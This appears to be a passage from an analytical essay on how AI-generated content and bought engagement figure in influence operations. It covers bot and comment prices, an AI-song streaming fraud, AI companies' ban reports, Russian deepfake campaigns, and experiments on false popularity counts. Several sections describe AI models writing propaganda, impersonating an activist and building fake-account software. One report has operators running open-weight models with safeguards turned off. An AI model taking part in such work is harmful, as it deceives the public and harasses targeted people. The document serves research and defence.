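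Monitoring by AI companies deters misuse less now that operators can switch to capable open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Musser calculated that a company could remove the incentive to misuse its model if it had a 10% chance of catching each harmful post. But even in 2023, monitoring was a weak deterrent if the operator could switch to an open model. If that model was 90% as reliable, the best possible monitoring would add less than $250,000 to the cost of ten million posts, or 2.5 cents per post. Open-weight models now write better than the company models of that time, so an operator producing short posts loses very little by switching. Monitoring can still help expose operators who use company models anyway.

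Musser covered only the cost of content and warned that a large network of accounts might cost more to maintain. Market prices help explain why, since an account costs almost nothing to buy and the expense comes from keeping it running and replacing it when it disappears.

### Automated posting

StratCom's 2025 test of automated posting, which succeeded on all seven platforms, used simple tools. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues wrote instructions for each type of post in a spreadsheet. OpenAI's GPT-4o generated the text, other models made the pictures and turned some into short clips, and a commercial automation service published the posts and recorded the results in the spreadsheet.

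For €10, StratCom could generate thousands of images or hundreds of videos, so an image cost a cent or less and a video a few cents. It used services that anyone could buy, including GPT-4o, which was already more than a year old. The test therefore shows what a small team without special skills could do in 2025. A well-funded operator could presumably do more.

A finished post from a convincing character costs more than the raw images. The Decoder's *AI-generated influencers flood social media with pro-Trump content ahead of midterms* cites an estimate of $1 to $3 per post from the co-founder of an AI advertising company, who also thought one person could easily manage the output of hundreds of such accounts. That is more than Musser's average for a written post, but it buys video of an invented person, which would otherwise require an actor. The estimate is a guess by someone in the business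 about other people's costs.

Publishing posts is also the easiest part of upkeep. Commercial services now offer to automate other parts of it. Marcus's *AI bot swarms threaten to undermine democracy* describes a venture-backed company that advertises control of thousands of social media accounts through physical devices, so that the activity looks human. AI can replace the people operating the phones in such a business, but better models don't reduce what the company has to spend on buying the phones and connecting them to a network.

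### Comments as a test

Comments are a useful test of premise 4 because, unlike likes, they contain text. COTSI cites StratCom's 2022 round, in which €10 bought about 200 comments, or 5 euro cents each. In the 2025 advertising test, Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues received 17,442 comments for €121, or 0.7 cents each, about a seventh of the 2022 price.

Some of the apparent fall in the price of comments occurred because sellers delivered far more comments than StratCom had ordered for Instagram and far fewer for other platforms. Assuming StratCom ordered equal numbers for each platform, almost nine tenths of the comments arrived on Instagram. Without the surplus there, €10 would have bought about 550 comments. That is still nearly three times the 2022 figure, but the estimate is based on one test.

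Sellers may also count different things as a comment, such as an emoji, a stock phrase like "great post" or a sentence about the actual picture. Software could deliver emojis and stock phrases in bulk long before language models existed, so a low price for them is not evidence that AI has made comments cheaper.

Retail prices suggest the opposite, since the shops Surfshark surveyed in August 2026 charged 9 to 29 cents per comment. But shops add a margin, so a better test is whether comments have become cheaper relative to likes from the same sellers.

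| Price of a comment divided by price of a like | Panels, 2020 | Two retail shops, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube | 4.7 | About 4 to 5.5 |
| Instagram | 17 | About 4 to 10 |

The 2026 figures are ranges because Surfshark gives only a range for the price of likes. The gap has narrowed on Instagram, as premise 4 implies, but there is no clear change on YouTube. Both comparisons depend on two shops, which may simply set a different margin for each product.

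Writing the comments can't account for much of their current price. Even at the top of Musser's range for 2023, a model could write 1,000 short comments for $24, about a quarter of the lowest retail price. The rest presumably covers the shop's profit and the cost of accounts whose comments a platform won't hide. If so, better models won't make comments much cheaper at these shops unless competition reduces the profit. But they may improve the comments, because a model can read each post and write a relevant reply for about the same price as generic praise.

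### Music streaming fraud

The clearest case of AI content combined with fake engagement is in music. As the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) explains, streaming services pay royalties from a limited pool, so someone who uploads songs and plays them with fake accounts takes money from other musicians.

Between 2017 and 2024, Michael Smith of North Carolina generated hundreds of thousands of songs with AI and used automated programs to play them billions of times (Help Net Security, *Fake AI songs streamed billions of times, netting fraudster $10 million*). He used up to 10,000 fake accounts at a time (Compton, 2026, *Man used AI songs and 10,000 bots to collect $8M*). In one month of 2023, these accounts produced 80.9 million streams (WSOC TV, 2026, *Cornelius man sentenced to prison for streaming music fraud scheme*).

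Prosecutors told the court that Smith needed so many songs because streaming services would have noticed an abnormal number of plays of a single one (The Washington Times, 2026). If he spread that month's streams over 200,000 songs, each received about 400 plays, or 13 a day. With only 100 songs, each would have needed 809,000 plays and looked like a sudden hit.

A large catalogue does less to hide the accounts than the songs. If 10,000 accounts split the plays equally, each played about 270 songs a day, which takes more than 13 hours at three minutes per song. The accounts also kept playing songs that led back to the same person. Methods that look for groups of accounts with shared targets could detect this pattern even when no individual song stands out.

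Cheap AI-generated songs thus reduced Smith's losses to detection, a saving that the formula for content costs leaves out. The quality of the music hardly mattered, because his profits came from a payment system and did not depend on anyone enjoying the songs.

Smith pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud on 19 March 2026 and agreed to forfeit $8,091,843.64. On 6 October a judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison, according to the US Department of Justice's *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison* (2026), which calls the case the department's first criminal prosecution of AI-assisted streaming fraud. Prosecutors had wanted closer to four years, according to Cooke's *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster* (2026).

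Data from Deezer, a French streaming service that detects AI-generated music, suggest that Smith's method has spread. Deezer was receiving 10,000 fully AI-generated songs a day in January 2025 (Music Business Worldwide, *Nearly a third of all tracks uploaded to Deezer*) and nearly 90,000 by October 2026, which on peak days was more than half of all new songs (Wendel, 2026, *AI music toggle lets users filter content*). Yet these songs accounted for only 1% to 3% of streams. Deezer found that up to 85% of the streams of AI songs in 2025 were fraudulent, compared with 8% for its whole catalogue (Music Business Worldwide, *60,000 AI tracks hit Deezer daily*).

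Most streaming fraud still doesn't involve AI songs. If AI songs made up 3% of Deezer's streams in 2025 and 85% of those streams were fraudulent, fake plays of AI songs were about 2.6% of all streams, or a third of the total fraud. The rest involved other music, so fake plays are profitable without AI, and AI has added a convenient supply of songs to play.

Genuine demand for the AI songs appears to be very small. If 85% of their streams are still fraudulent, genuine streams of these songs make up between 0.15% and 0.45% of all streams on Deezer. This is partly because Deezer excludes AI songs from its recommendations. Deezer also sells its detection tool, so it benefits when the problem looks large. Some people listen to AI music elsewhere. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that nearly 57% of the more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer in October already had at least one AI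 song in their playlists, although one song is a low threshold.

Deezer has responded mainly by excluding fraudulent streams from royalty payments, which makes them worthless to whoever bought them even if the accounts behind them survive. In July 2026 it also announced that it would delete songs linked to fraud or unplayed for several months (Belfiore 2026, *Deezer : plus de la moitié des titres soumis chaque jour*). That makes a huge catalogue more expensive to maintain, because the owner has to direct some fake plays to every song to keep it from being deleted.

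### The swarms argument

Schroeder and colleagues, in a paper on AI swarms published in *Science* in January 2026, expect the largest savings in upkeep. A single operator could run thousands of personas that coordinate in real time and stay active around the clock. The agents could map a social network, find potentially receptive communities and adapt to the way each one talks. They could also test different versions of a message and keep the ones that worked.

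At the price StratCom found, 5,000 X accounts for such a swarm would cost €65. The operator would also need enough devices and internet connections to keep the accounts from looking like one user.

The agents' ability to like each other's posts would save little money. A swarm of 1,000 agents could give a post at most about 1,000 likes, which anyone can buy at retail for $10 to $25. A swarm would offer something new because its agents could remember earlier conversations and answer questions. Hiring a thousand people to do that through the trade in fake engagement has never been cheap, which is consistent with the large saving in the example of the 100 personas.

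Schroeder and colleagues also suggest that swarms could run "millions of micro-A/B tests", which show different versions of a message to two groups of people. Models can write the versions for almost nothing, but each test requires real people to react. Suppose 1% of readers reply to one version and 1.2% to the other. By the usual statistical standards, an operator would need about 43,000 readers per version to detect that difference reliably, or about 85,000 in all. A million such tests would require 85 billion real views. Distinguishing 1% from 2% would take only about 2,300 readers per version. Testing could therefore help a swarm discard its worst messages quickly, but finding small improvements would take a very large audience.

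Most past influence operations had little effect, but CXOTalk's *How AI Swarms Weaponize Disinformation*, which features Schroeder and his co-author Jonas Kunst, presents them as an unreliable baseline because swarms have a different structure. This is a fair point about operations that failed because they ran out of writers, but it is less persuasive about those that had plenty of content and no readers. Schroeder and colleagues themselves mention that people may come to rely more on professional journalism, which could reduce some of the harm.

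### Attention as the scarce resource

Sceptics reply that influence operations lack attention, not content. At StratCom's prices, an operator could generate, say, 300 videos for €10 and spend another €10 on advertising to buy about 16,000 views, or 53 per video. If the videos were free, the operator would spend half as much but get no more views. Deezer's figures show the same imbalance on a larger scale. AI-generated music makes up around half of the new songs on some days but attracts very few real listeners.

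Attention also becomes harder to win when content is cheap for everyone to produce. If the number of posts doubles while people spend the same time reading, the average post gets half as much attention. An operator may then have to publish twice as many posts to get the same total attention as before.

Operators can reach an existing audience instead of building one, as the newer fake accounts in Cyabra's comparison did by commenting under posts by journalists and influencers. The lower cost of AI writing matters here because each comment has to fit a different post. But space near the top of a discussion is limited, so thousands of automated comments can't all appear there.

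Getting attention is also much less of a constraint when an operation isn't aimed at the general public. Schroeder and colleagues warn that swarms could harass individual politicians, academics or dissidents with tailored abuse. A journalist who receives 2,000 hostile messages will notice them even if nobody else does, and may stop writing before a platform works out that the senders are fake. Schroeder and colleagues also describe networks of websites that seem to exist mainly so that AI companies' software will collect their articles as training data. Like Smith, who needed hardly any listeners, these networks can work with hardly any human readers.

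Cheap AI-generated content may even increase demand for fake engagement. Schroeder and colleagues expect that when AI posts fill people's feeds, both users and ranking algorithms will rely more on signs of trust such as follower counts and verification badges. They worry that this would favour celebrities over ordinary people. It would also favour anyone willing to pay $14 to $20 for 1,000 followers, because readers would take a high follower count as a sign that an account is real. Schroeder and colleagues therefore call disrupting the market for fake engagement a key priority, and suggest that platforms discount fake engagement when they rank posts and share revenue.

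## What AI-assisted operations have done with fake engagement

Most influence operations that investigators have caught using AI reached few real people. Their fake engagement raised the counts on their posts but rarely brought in readers. The operations with larger real audiences mostly relied on the existing audiences of broadcasters, influencers or celebrities. The known cases therefore support premise 4, that AI makes content and upkeep cheap, much more strongly than the conclusion that small actors can manipulate opinion at scale.

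### Anthropic's nine cases

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine influence operations that used its model Claude. The company banned the accounts behind them between December 2025 and August 2026. The table gives Anthropic's rating of each operation on the Breakout Scale, where Category Six is the highest.

| Operation | What Claude did | How the operation spread its content | Category |
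|---|---|---|---|
| Kenyan political posts | Wrote and polished tweets in batches of 50 | Fake accounts and local influencers | One |
| News sites run by a French advertising agency | Wrote or rewrote at least 8,913 articles | About 70 matching X accounts and more than 250 commenting accounts | Two |
| Malaysian election platform | Built the software, rewrote news and drafted false dossiers | About 1,000 fake X accounts | Two |
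| Network linked to an exiled Iranian opposition group | Impersonated an activist and profiled people inside Iran | The group's television, radio and social media outlets | Two |
| Three Iranian state-aligned institutions | Wrote campaign plans, personas and posts | Paid campaigns on more than 100 channels on Iranian platforms | Three |
| False news for rural Bangladesh | Wrote at least 300 stories and 1,500 headlines | Facebook, YouTube and TikTok videos | Three |
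| Campaign linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates | Wrote reports, dossiers and testimony for the United Nations | About 300 fake influencer accounts | Three |
| Russian operation in the Central African Republic | Wrote scripts, posts and staff contracts | A local radio station and Telegram channels | Four |
| Russian state media desks | Wrote articles, captions and voiceover scripts | The outlets' own channels and broadcasts | Not rated |

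Anthropic found that most of the content drew little or no authentic engagement. The content reached the most real people through state media, which already had listeners and viewers.

Some of the higher ratings look generous. On Nimmo's original scale, an operation that runs on several platforms but breaks out on none belongs in Category Two. Anthropic placed the Bangladeshi operation in Category Three because matching videos appeared on several platforms, although it found no evidence that they reached anyone beyond the accounts that posted them. The Emirati campaign's Category Three rating also rests on the number of platforms it used. In the Central African case, the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, had created and funded the radio station that broadcast the material, so the broadcast was not a breakout. Other local news outlets also carried the material, however.

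An operation with a low rating can still do harm. The network linked to the Iranian opposition had Claude study about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist and then hold live conversations with his contacts in his style. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts didn't realise they were talking to an impersonator. The impersonators also sent a made-up news headline to more than 30 people at once. They didn't need fake engagement, because the contacts already trusted the activist.

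### A platform with a setting for artificial views

The Malaysian platform is the clearest case of an AI-assisted operation that produced its own fake engagement. Anthropic linked the platform to a technology company in Istanbul that sold access to it. The operators used Claude to combine census data and millions of voter records into profiles of all 222 parliamentary constituencies. They also used Claude to build the software that ran the fake accounts. The software maintained each account for a while before using it, so that the account would seem real.

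Customers could set how many artificial views each target should receive. Anthropic saw a request for one million views on the account of Malaysia's sitting prime minister. The request shows who stood to benefit, but not who made it or whether the prime minister knew about it.

The platform's dashboards counted the likes and views its fake accounts had generated for each target. For one senior government official, the totals were in the millions. Anthropic warns that these figures come from the operator's own tools and that it cannot verify them. A company that sells views also has a reason to overstate them. Even accurate figures would measure only the fake engagement the platform produced, not how many Malaysians saw a post.

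A million views would cost only about €64 at the price StratCom paid on X in 2025, and 1,000 X accounts would cost another €13. The expensive parts of such a platform are the software and the voter analysis, which would normally require programmers and data analysts. Claude reduced those costs, which the example budgets for personas in the previous section left out. Cheaper software may matter more to a company with many customers than to a single propagandist, because the company can use the same software for each customer.

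Anthropic found no evidence that the content spread into real communities. The platform's fake news site had a YouTube channel with a single video. The operator sought a contract with Malaysia's communications regulator, apparently without success.

The number of accounts also had a precedent. In July 2024 the US Department of Justice announced that it had searched 968 X accounts belonging to a Russian bot farm, which used AI to create fake profiles, and had seized two of its domains. The department linked the farm to Russian state media and intelligence. Two years later, a private company was offering a network of similar size commercially.

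### Seventy news sites with their own commenters

The French advertising agency used Claude to write articles in about 20 languages for about 70 websites that posed as independent local newsrooms. Each site had invented journalists and its own X account. More than 250 other accounts, many with AI-generated faces, commented on and shared the articles. The agency had no consistent politics. It sometimes rewrote the same story with opposite slants for different audiences, which suggested to Anthropic that the agency worked for paying clients.

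Only 318 of the network's 8,913 articles (3.6%) focused on the Democratic Republic of Congo, yet its account for Congolese news was the most shared in the whole operation during the first weeks. The operator had also tied most of the fake personas following the network at the time to Congo, so an observer who took the shares as genuine might have wrongly concluded that Congolese readers liked the articles.

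The coordination was visible even though the writing varied. On 11 September 2025 the sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other, adapting the tone to each region. The operator had also registered all the domains within ten weeks and hosted the sites together. This supports the expectation that timing and shared infrastructure still expose a network when AI makes its text less repetitive.

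Anthropic rated the operation Category Two and says it acted early, before the network could build a real audience. But the operator had created most of the accounts by July 2025, and Anthropic's report covers bans from December onwards. The network therefore had at least four months to attract readers, and most of its known articles still got little visible response. Readers may not have been its only target, since the agency also designed the articles to raise the sites' search rankings.

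### 200,000 views in an hour

In September 2026, a Russian operation known as Matryoshka put out videos on X in which American celebrities appeared to tell people not to vote for Democrats in the midterm elections of 3 November. *Russia's Matryoshka bots impersonate celebrities in new campaign targeting U.S. midterms* (The Insider, 2026) reported on 16 of the videos, which had been identified by Antibot4Navalny, a project that tracks pro-Russian bots. *Russia Shifts Its Matryoshka Network Toward the U.S. Midterms* (Lautman, 2026) explains that the makers took real footage, manipulated the audio and added CNN's logo.

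Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation that attributed the operation's view counts to fake engagement. The posts gained up to 200,000 views in the first hour, after which the counts stopped rising. They received almost no likes or reposts.

The sudden stop is stronger evidence of fraud than the lack of likes. StratCom's advertisements received only about one like per thousand views, so even 200,000 real views of a dull video might produce no more than 200 likes. But views from a real audience usually build and taper off gradually. A count that jumps and then stops looks more like a seller completing an order. If the bought views had attracted real viewers, the count would have kept rising.

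Mother Jones estimated the real audience of one such post at only a few thousand people. That estimate is less certain than the pattern in the view counts because it comes second-hand from The Stochastic Parrot's *Russia's Bots Manufactured the Number* (2026), an automated digest of press coverage. If 3,000 people saw a post with 200,000 views, about 98.5% of the views were fake. According to the digest, AFP was more careful than Bloomberg in attributing the videos, writing that they "appear to be the work of" Matryoshka.

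At StratCom's price, 200,000 views on X cost about €13. The same amount spent on StratCom's advertisements bought about 20,000 views, most presumably from real people. Matryoshka may therefore have paid for a much smaller audience than it could have bought through open advertising, although a platform would probably reject an advertisement with a forged CNN logo.

The operation's earlier posts also drew little real engagement. *Investigation* (2024), by DFRLab, a research group at the American think tank the Atlantic Council, examined fake videos about fraud in the 2024 US election. None had reached 7,000 views. One had 291 likes but no replies or reposts, and almost all the accounts that reposted other videos belonged to a bot network. The accounts behind one post also routinely promoted cryptocurrency. This suggests that they were for hire, since the accounts that filled StratCom's orders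 often promoted cryptocurrency too.

Odessa Journal summarises a later analysis by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation that studies extremism and disinformation. Matryoshka's posts on Bluesky averaged less than one like each. Some of its TikTok videos had ten times more likes than views, which makes sense only if someone bought likes without buying views. View counts alone would suggest that the operation grew almost thirtyfold between the 2024 election and the 2026 midterms, but likes and reposts show no such growth.

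The operation continued after it failed to reach Americans. The Insider's *Russia’s Matryoshka bot network launches new campaign ahead of Spanish general election* (2026) reported that it had moved on to Spain's election of 29 November, with videos designed to look like news reports. The operation may have continued partly because it costs little to run. The operators' superiors may also judge them by view counts, in which case the fake views would serve their purpose even if no voter saw the videos.

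### How false stories reach real people

Storm-1516, the Russian campaign that invented the stories about Zelenskyy's extravagance, relies more on people who already have followers. In October 2026 it probably also produced videos that falsely accused two Democratic candidates for the US Senate, Sherrod Brown in Ohio and James Talarico in Texas. In MPR News' *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026), Linvill says that accounts that shared the new videos had also shared the campaign's earlier material. Hany Farid, a Dartmouth professor who studies deepfakes, thought AI had probably generated the Talarico video, but he called the Brown video a "fairly low-tech fake".

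One post about Talarico gained more than 1.3 million views, according to Meduza. The view count alone doesn't show that many people saw the video, since 1.3 million views on X would cost about €83 at StratCom's price. X removed the first posts and suspended the accounts behind them, but MPR News reports that copies were still online on 27 October, some with hundreds of shares. These copies are somewhat better evidence of a large audience, but shares can also be fake. A proper estimate would require examining who shared the videos, or measuring how much people talked about the accusations, as Warren and Linvill did for Zelenskyy.

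The videos could do harm without a large audience. The video about Brown used the name and photograph of a former intern and attributed invented allegations to her. She said it damaged her reputation as well as the senator's.

City Desk's *A Russian fake news ring was struggling then it targeted USAID* (2025) describes how such a video can break out. A Russian group made a fake report with the branding of E! News, an entertainment channel, and Elon Musk reposted it. Linvill says the video had first gone to a network of pro-Russian influencers with real followers. He compared the group's general approach to throwing spaghetti at a wall. AI helps with this approach by making each attempt cheaper, but the group still needed influencers to spread the video and a celebrity to spread it much further. A celebrity's repost is enough to place an operation in Category Five on Nimmo's scale.

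AI-generated political content can also find an audience without influencers. DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (2026) found 26 English- and Russian-language channels that published sensational videos about politics and war. Some posted near-identical videos, and eight stopped and restarted at the same times. Despite this coordination, DFRLab describes the content as designed to farm views, which makes it different from an operation meant to sway the public.

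Most of these views were probably real, because buying them would have been a poor investment. Two billion YouTube views would cost $4.2 million at the median panel price in 2020, and $13.4 million at the retail price in 2026. If most were real, cheap AI content can attract huge numbers of views when it gives people what they already want to watch. That weakens the sceptics' claim that production is never the constraint. Propagandists face a harder task, because their content has to carry their message as well as appeal to viewers.

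### Accounts that agents opened and ran

In the first half of 2026, AI agents ran entire influence campaigns, from opening fake accounts to coordinating their posts. *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), a news report based largely on unnamed US officials and security researchers, describes campaigns backed by the Iranian and Chinese states and two others traced to private companies in Israel. Operators used Chinese open-weight models, usually with the safeguards turned off, and deployed hundreds of agents on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok.

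These campaigns are the closest known examples of the swarms that Schroeder and colleagues predicted. They are also the strongest evidence in this record for premise 4, because the agents did the upkeep that people used to do. Kyle Chan, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, points out that no company can shut down a model that runs on the operator's own hardware. In August, Meta called such automation a "technically significant development", but people familiar with the campaigns called them crude.

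Iran's fake accounts posed as ordinary Americans in large cities. They posted memes and criticism of Republicans, and tagged journalists and politicians in comments. They had nearly 80,000 followers, according to *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps*. That would be a substantial audience if the followers were real and each followed only one account, but anyone can buy 80,000 followers at retail for $1,120 to $1,600. Without an analysis of the followers, we can't tell whether the operation succeeded or fake accounts were following each other. Any replies from the journalists would be more informative.

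One of the Israeli companies used agents to create thousands of accounts over the summer. The accounts replied to posts about Israel's approaching election, some supporting Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu and others opposing him. A client who wanted one side to win would have little use for both, so the company may have been demonstrating its product, serving several clients or trying to inflame the argument.

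The reach of such replies is much harder to measure than that of ordinary posts, because a reply's visibility depends on the discussion around it. An investigator can count the replies the agents posted, but only the platform has data on how many users scrolled far enough to see them.

### Chinese accounts and American data centres

The Chinese-linked accounts that OpenAI banned in 2026 used ChatGPT mainly to write short comments and make images. The group that complained about data centres probably worked for a private technology company with Chinese provincial governments as clients. Its members also asked for code to automate logins and uploaded a work report about Facebook that recommended building believable everyday personas, keeping backup accounts and combining ordinary posts with paid advertisements. The operators therefore planned to buy reach directly from the platform, as StratCom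 did in its advertising test.

A second group criticised American technology policy and tariffs. OpenAI connected it to X accounts that falsely claimed that hackers had stolen their ChatGPT data. The accounts replied to the same post by an unrelated verified user and reposted each other, which produced a little fake engagement but no audience. Most had few or no followers, and X had apparently suspended all of them before OpenAI finished its assessment. OpenAI rated the activity Category One.

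X announced a much larger discovery in August. *X claims it found a Chinese bot farm* (Moon, 2026) reports that the platform had found 200,000 Chinese bots, 200 of which focused on criticising AI data centres. TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* adds that the posts targeted and amplified content from real American citizens.

This tactic makes the fake accounts' contribution hard to isolate. Many Americans sincerely object to the cost of data centres. If bots share a real person's complaint, the complaint is still genuine, even though its share count is partly fake. To estimate the bots' effect, X would have to compare those posts with similar complaints that no bot had amplified.

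Both the size of the network and its connection to data centres are easy to exaggerate. At StratCom's price, 200,000 X accounts would cost about €2,600, so a network of this size doesn't imply a large budget. Only one account in a thousand dealt with data centres, yet both news outlets put that subject in their headlines.

### Whether successful operations escape notice

The exposed operations may be mainly the clumsy ones. Investigators noticed Matryoshka's fake views partly because the counts froze. An operator who bought views gradually, with a plausible number of likes, would be harder to spot.

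Success can also make exposure more likely, since more people see a popular post and can report it. Suppose that one operation in ten reaches a real audience. If investigators were three times as likely to expose a failure as a success, only 3.6% of exposed operations would be successful. If success instead doubled the chance of exposure, the share would be 18%. The success rate among exposed operations could therefore be lower or higher than the true rate, and nobody has measured the difference.

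Popularity should matter less in AI companies' cases, since a company can catch an operation before it has an audience. But banning the operator may prevent the operation from growing, which Anthropic says happened in several of its cases. In such cases, low reach reflects the ban as well as the operation's weakness.

Anthropic also chose its nine cases because they were notable or novel, and says they are not typical misuse. If cases chosen for their importance drew so little authentic engagement, typical cases probably reached even fewer people. The inference is weaker if Anthropic chose the cases for their unusual techniques, which seems likely for some of them.

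AI companies can't see operations that run open-weight models, but the Iranian, Chinese and Israeli campaigns show that social media companies and intelligence agencies can still find some of them. A careful operator with a modest network and its own model would have the best chance of going unnoticed. AI is also supposed to make this kind of operation affordable, so the known cases provide the least evidence about the operations for which alarm about AI is most plausible.

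Successful operations are sometimes discovered. The two that OpenAI rated 4 and 5 relied on credible personas, which fits the broader pattern that operations gained more reach from audiences that others had built than from fake engagement.

### Who reports the cases

The companies that expose influence operations have an interest in how the public sees those operations. An AI company that publishes its bans can present itself as vigilant. It also benefits if an operation looks sophisticated enough to be worth stopping but too unsuccessful for anyone to blame its model. OpenAI had further reasons to publicise the Chinese accounts, because some attacked the company and others opposed the data centres it depends on. Its report presents data centres as a foundation of American technological leadership. X belongs to a group that also builds AI data centres, so it too gains if people associate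 opposition to data centres with Chinese bots.

These interests don't make the findings false. OpenAI rated the operation that attacked it in the lowest category, although a higher rating would have made a better story. The greater risk is that a company will publish only the cases that suit it, and readers have no way to tell.

Governments and politicians have interests too. The claim that US intelligence had found Russian interference in the midterms came from Senator Mark Warner and Representative Jim Himes, who described a classified report. Both are Democrats, and most of the videos attacked their party, although Meduza reports that the two also thought Russia might target Republicans who support Ukraine.

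In October 2026 a story spread, repeated by Zelenskyy among others, that Ukrainian drone strikes on the data centres of Yandex, a Russian technology company, had silenced many Russian propaganda bots. DiResta (2026), in *The Russian Bots Went Silent. Or Did They?*, traced the story to a real chart of falling automated internet traffic but found no evidence that propaganda bots had disappeared. Much of the support for it came from people who felt that social media had become more pleasant. DiResta says such claims are harder to check because researchers are losing access to platform data. City Desk reports that X and Meta have closed tools that researchers used for this work.

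Attention also goes mainly to foreign states, though domestic campaigns can use the same methods. *Αμερικανικές εκλογές* (Νιάκα, 2026) describes dozens of videos in which apparently spontaneous citizens supported a Democratic candidate in Michigan. The videos collected millions of views and came from paid accounts, mainly in India. The Kenyan operation in Anthropic's report was also domestic, and its operator used the same method to advertise retail brands.

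Journalists can still count bot comments independently where a platform leaves its comments public. In *Фабрика суспільної думки*, Романишин, Міхальков and colleagues (2026) analysed 94 million comments on 116 Ukrainian YouTube channels for the data journalism outlet Texty. They attributed more than 8 million of them, or about 8.5%, to 42,000 bots active since Russia's full-scale invasion. The bots commented on most of the videos studied and were often the first to comment on news videos.

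These comments probably had real readers, because they appeared on channels that already had an audience. But the result depends on how accurately the journalists identified bots. The accounts averaged about 190 comments each over more than four years. An enthusiastic viewer could easily write that many, so the journalists could not have distinguished most of the accounts from real people by volume alone.

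## Whether inflated numbers change what people think

Inflated numbers can make people slightly more likely to approve of something, but hardly any evidence shows that they change political views. The human half of premise 5 is therefore much weaker than the earlier premises about cheap accounts and engagement.

A false count could affect people in four ways. They may look at a post because it seems popular, approve of it because others seem to, overestimate how many people agree with it, or change their own view. Evidence for one of these effects is not evidence for another, because someone can click on a video with a million views and dislike it, or believe that most people support a party and still vote against it.

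### Real and false download counts

*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) reports the best-known experiment on popularity counts. On a website called Music Lab, 14,341 people could listen to 48 unknown songs and download the ones they liked. Some saw only the names of the songs and bands, while others also saw how many earlier visitors had downloaded each song. The researchers split this second group into eight "worlds" with separate counts so they could watch the same market develop eight times.

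In all eight worlds, downloads were more concentrated on a few hits than among visitors who saw no counts, and the hits differed from world to world. The best songs, judged by how well they did without counts, rarely did badly, and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

The songs first appeared in random order. When the researchers repeated the experiment with a list sorted by downloads, success became even more unequal. The sorted list combined the effect of the counts with the effect of position, because popular songs were also easier to find. Counts may have guided attention even when the order was random. *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* (van de Rijt, 2019) suggests that visitors couldn't try all 48 songs, so they mostly sampled the popular ones and downloaded what they liked. If so, the counts influenced which songs people tried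 more than they changed anyone's taste.

Those counts were genuine. In 2008 Salganik and Watts tested false ones by inverting the ranking in two worlds. They swapped the download count and list position of the most popular song with those of the least popular, the second with the second-last, and so on. People then downloaded the weaker songs more than their quality deserved. But van de Rijt reanalysed the data and found that the false lead shrank in every pair where the swap had put the weaker song ahead. Among the second half of visitors after the swap, the song that had been top beat the one that had been bottom by 75 downloads to 74 in one world and by 99 to 58 in the other. The experiment ended before all the false leads had disappeared.

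### How long a false lead lasts

A false lead can sustain itself only if the share of people choosing the leading option is at least as high as the share displayed. Suppose that 15% of people would choose option A on their own, but the count shows 95% choosing it. If people give equal weight to their own preference and to the count, 55% will choose A. That is a majority but far below 95%, so A's displayed share falls, and people who choose later feel less pressure to pick it.

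The correction can still be slow, because the false votes stay in the total. Let *q* be the share of people who would choose A on their own and *w* the weight they give to the count. If the displayed share for A is *s*, a newcomer chooses A with probability (1 − *w*)*q* + *ws*. After *n* real votes on top of *N* false ones, the gap between the displayed share and *q* is roughly (*N* / (*N* + *n*))^(1 − *w*) times its original size.

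With 100 opening votes in the example above, most newcomers choose the other option after about 30 real votes, but A stays ahead in the displayed count until about 420 people have voted. With 10,000 opening votes, A stays ahead until about 42,000 people have voted. Few posts with bought engagement attract that many real users, so their counts would stay misleading, but only a small audience would see them.

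Van de Rijt ran an experiment long enough to observe the whole process. He asked 5,068 people to choose between two options on seven subjects, including wallpaper, music, environmental proposals and film stars running for president. He picked pairs that were hard to choose between, so that social influence was most likely to affect the choice. In each pair, the weaker option started with about 93% of the displayed votes.

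The first 100 participants chose the weaker option about half the time, compared with 31% to 41% in a group that saw no counts. Later participants preferred the stronger option, which eventually overtook the weaker one in all seven cases. Over the whole experiment, the false lead added at most 4.5 percentage points to the weaker option's support. That increase was for the environmental proposals, the only subject with a statistically significant difference from the group that saw no counts.

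In another group, the more popular an option was, the more often people saw it, so many never got the chance to choose the less popular one. The weaker option kept its lead in two of the seven cases, the election and the environmental proposals, which were also the two closest to politics. False popularity may therefore last longer when it determines what people see, as it can in a recommender system, than when it is only a number beside a post.

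### Arbitrary votes, donations and signatures

Experiments on working websites have tested whether a small, undeserved head start attracts real support. In a five-month experiment, Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor gave arbitrary first votes to comments on a news site, covering 101,281 comments according to MIT News. A positive first vote made later positive ratings 32% more likely and raised final ratings by 25% on average, while readers corrected negative votes, according to the abstract reproduced in The Living Library's *Social Influence Bias*.

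The 32% is a relative increase. If five readers in a hundred would otherwise have voted for a comment, between six and seven did so after the false vote. Some of the increase came from more readers voting, rather than from readers changing their opinion of the comment. The difference between the effects of positive and negative votes suggests that inflating one's own popularity is easier than damaging someone else's.

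Van de Rijt and other researchers tried the same idea with money in 2014. SUNY reports that they contributed to 100 of 200 new projects on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, and that the funded projects were about twice as likely to receive more. But according to *Success really does breed success, unique online experiments find* (2014), projects that received four donations did not attract significantly more support than those that received one, and were no more likely to reach their funding goals.

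If likes work the same way, the first few may have far more effect than the next thousand. A buyer could then get much of the benefit from a small order and would gain little more from a huge one. StratCom also found that platforms often miss small orders.

The effects look much weaker for political petitions.

| Setting | Head start | What other people then did |
|---|---|---|
| Kickstarter projects | Four donations instead of none | Gave 8.2 times as many donations |
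| Product reviews on Epinions | Four positive ratings instead of none | Gave 1.2 times as many positive ratings |
| Change.org petitions, first experiment | 12 extra signatures | Added 2.32 signatures instead of 1.74, which could be chance |
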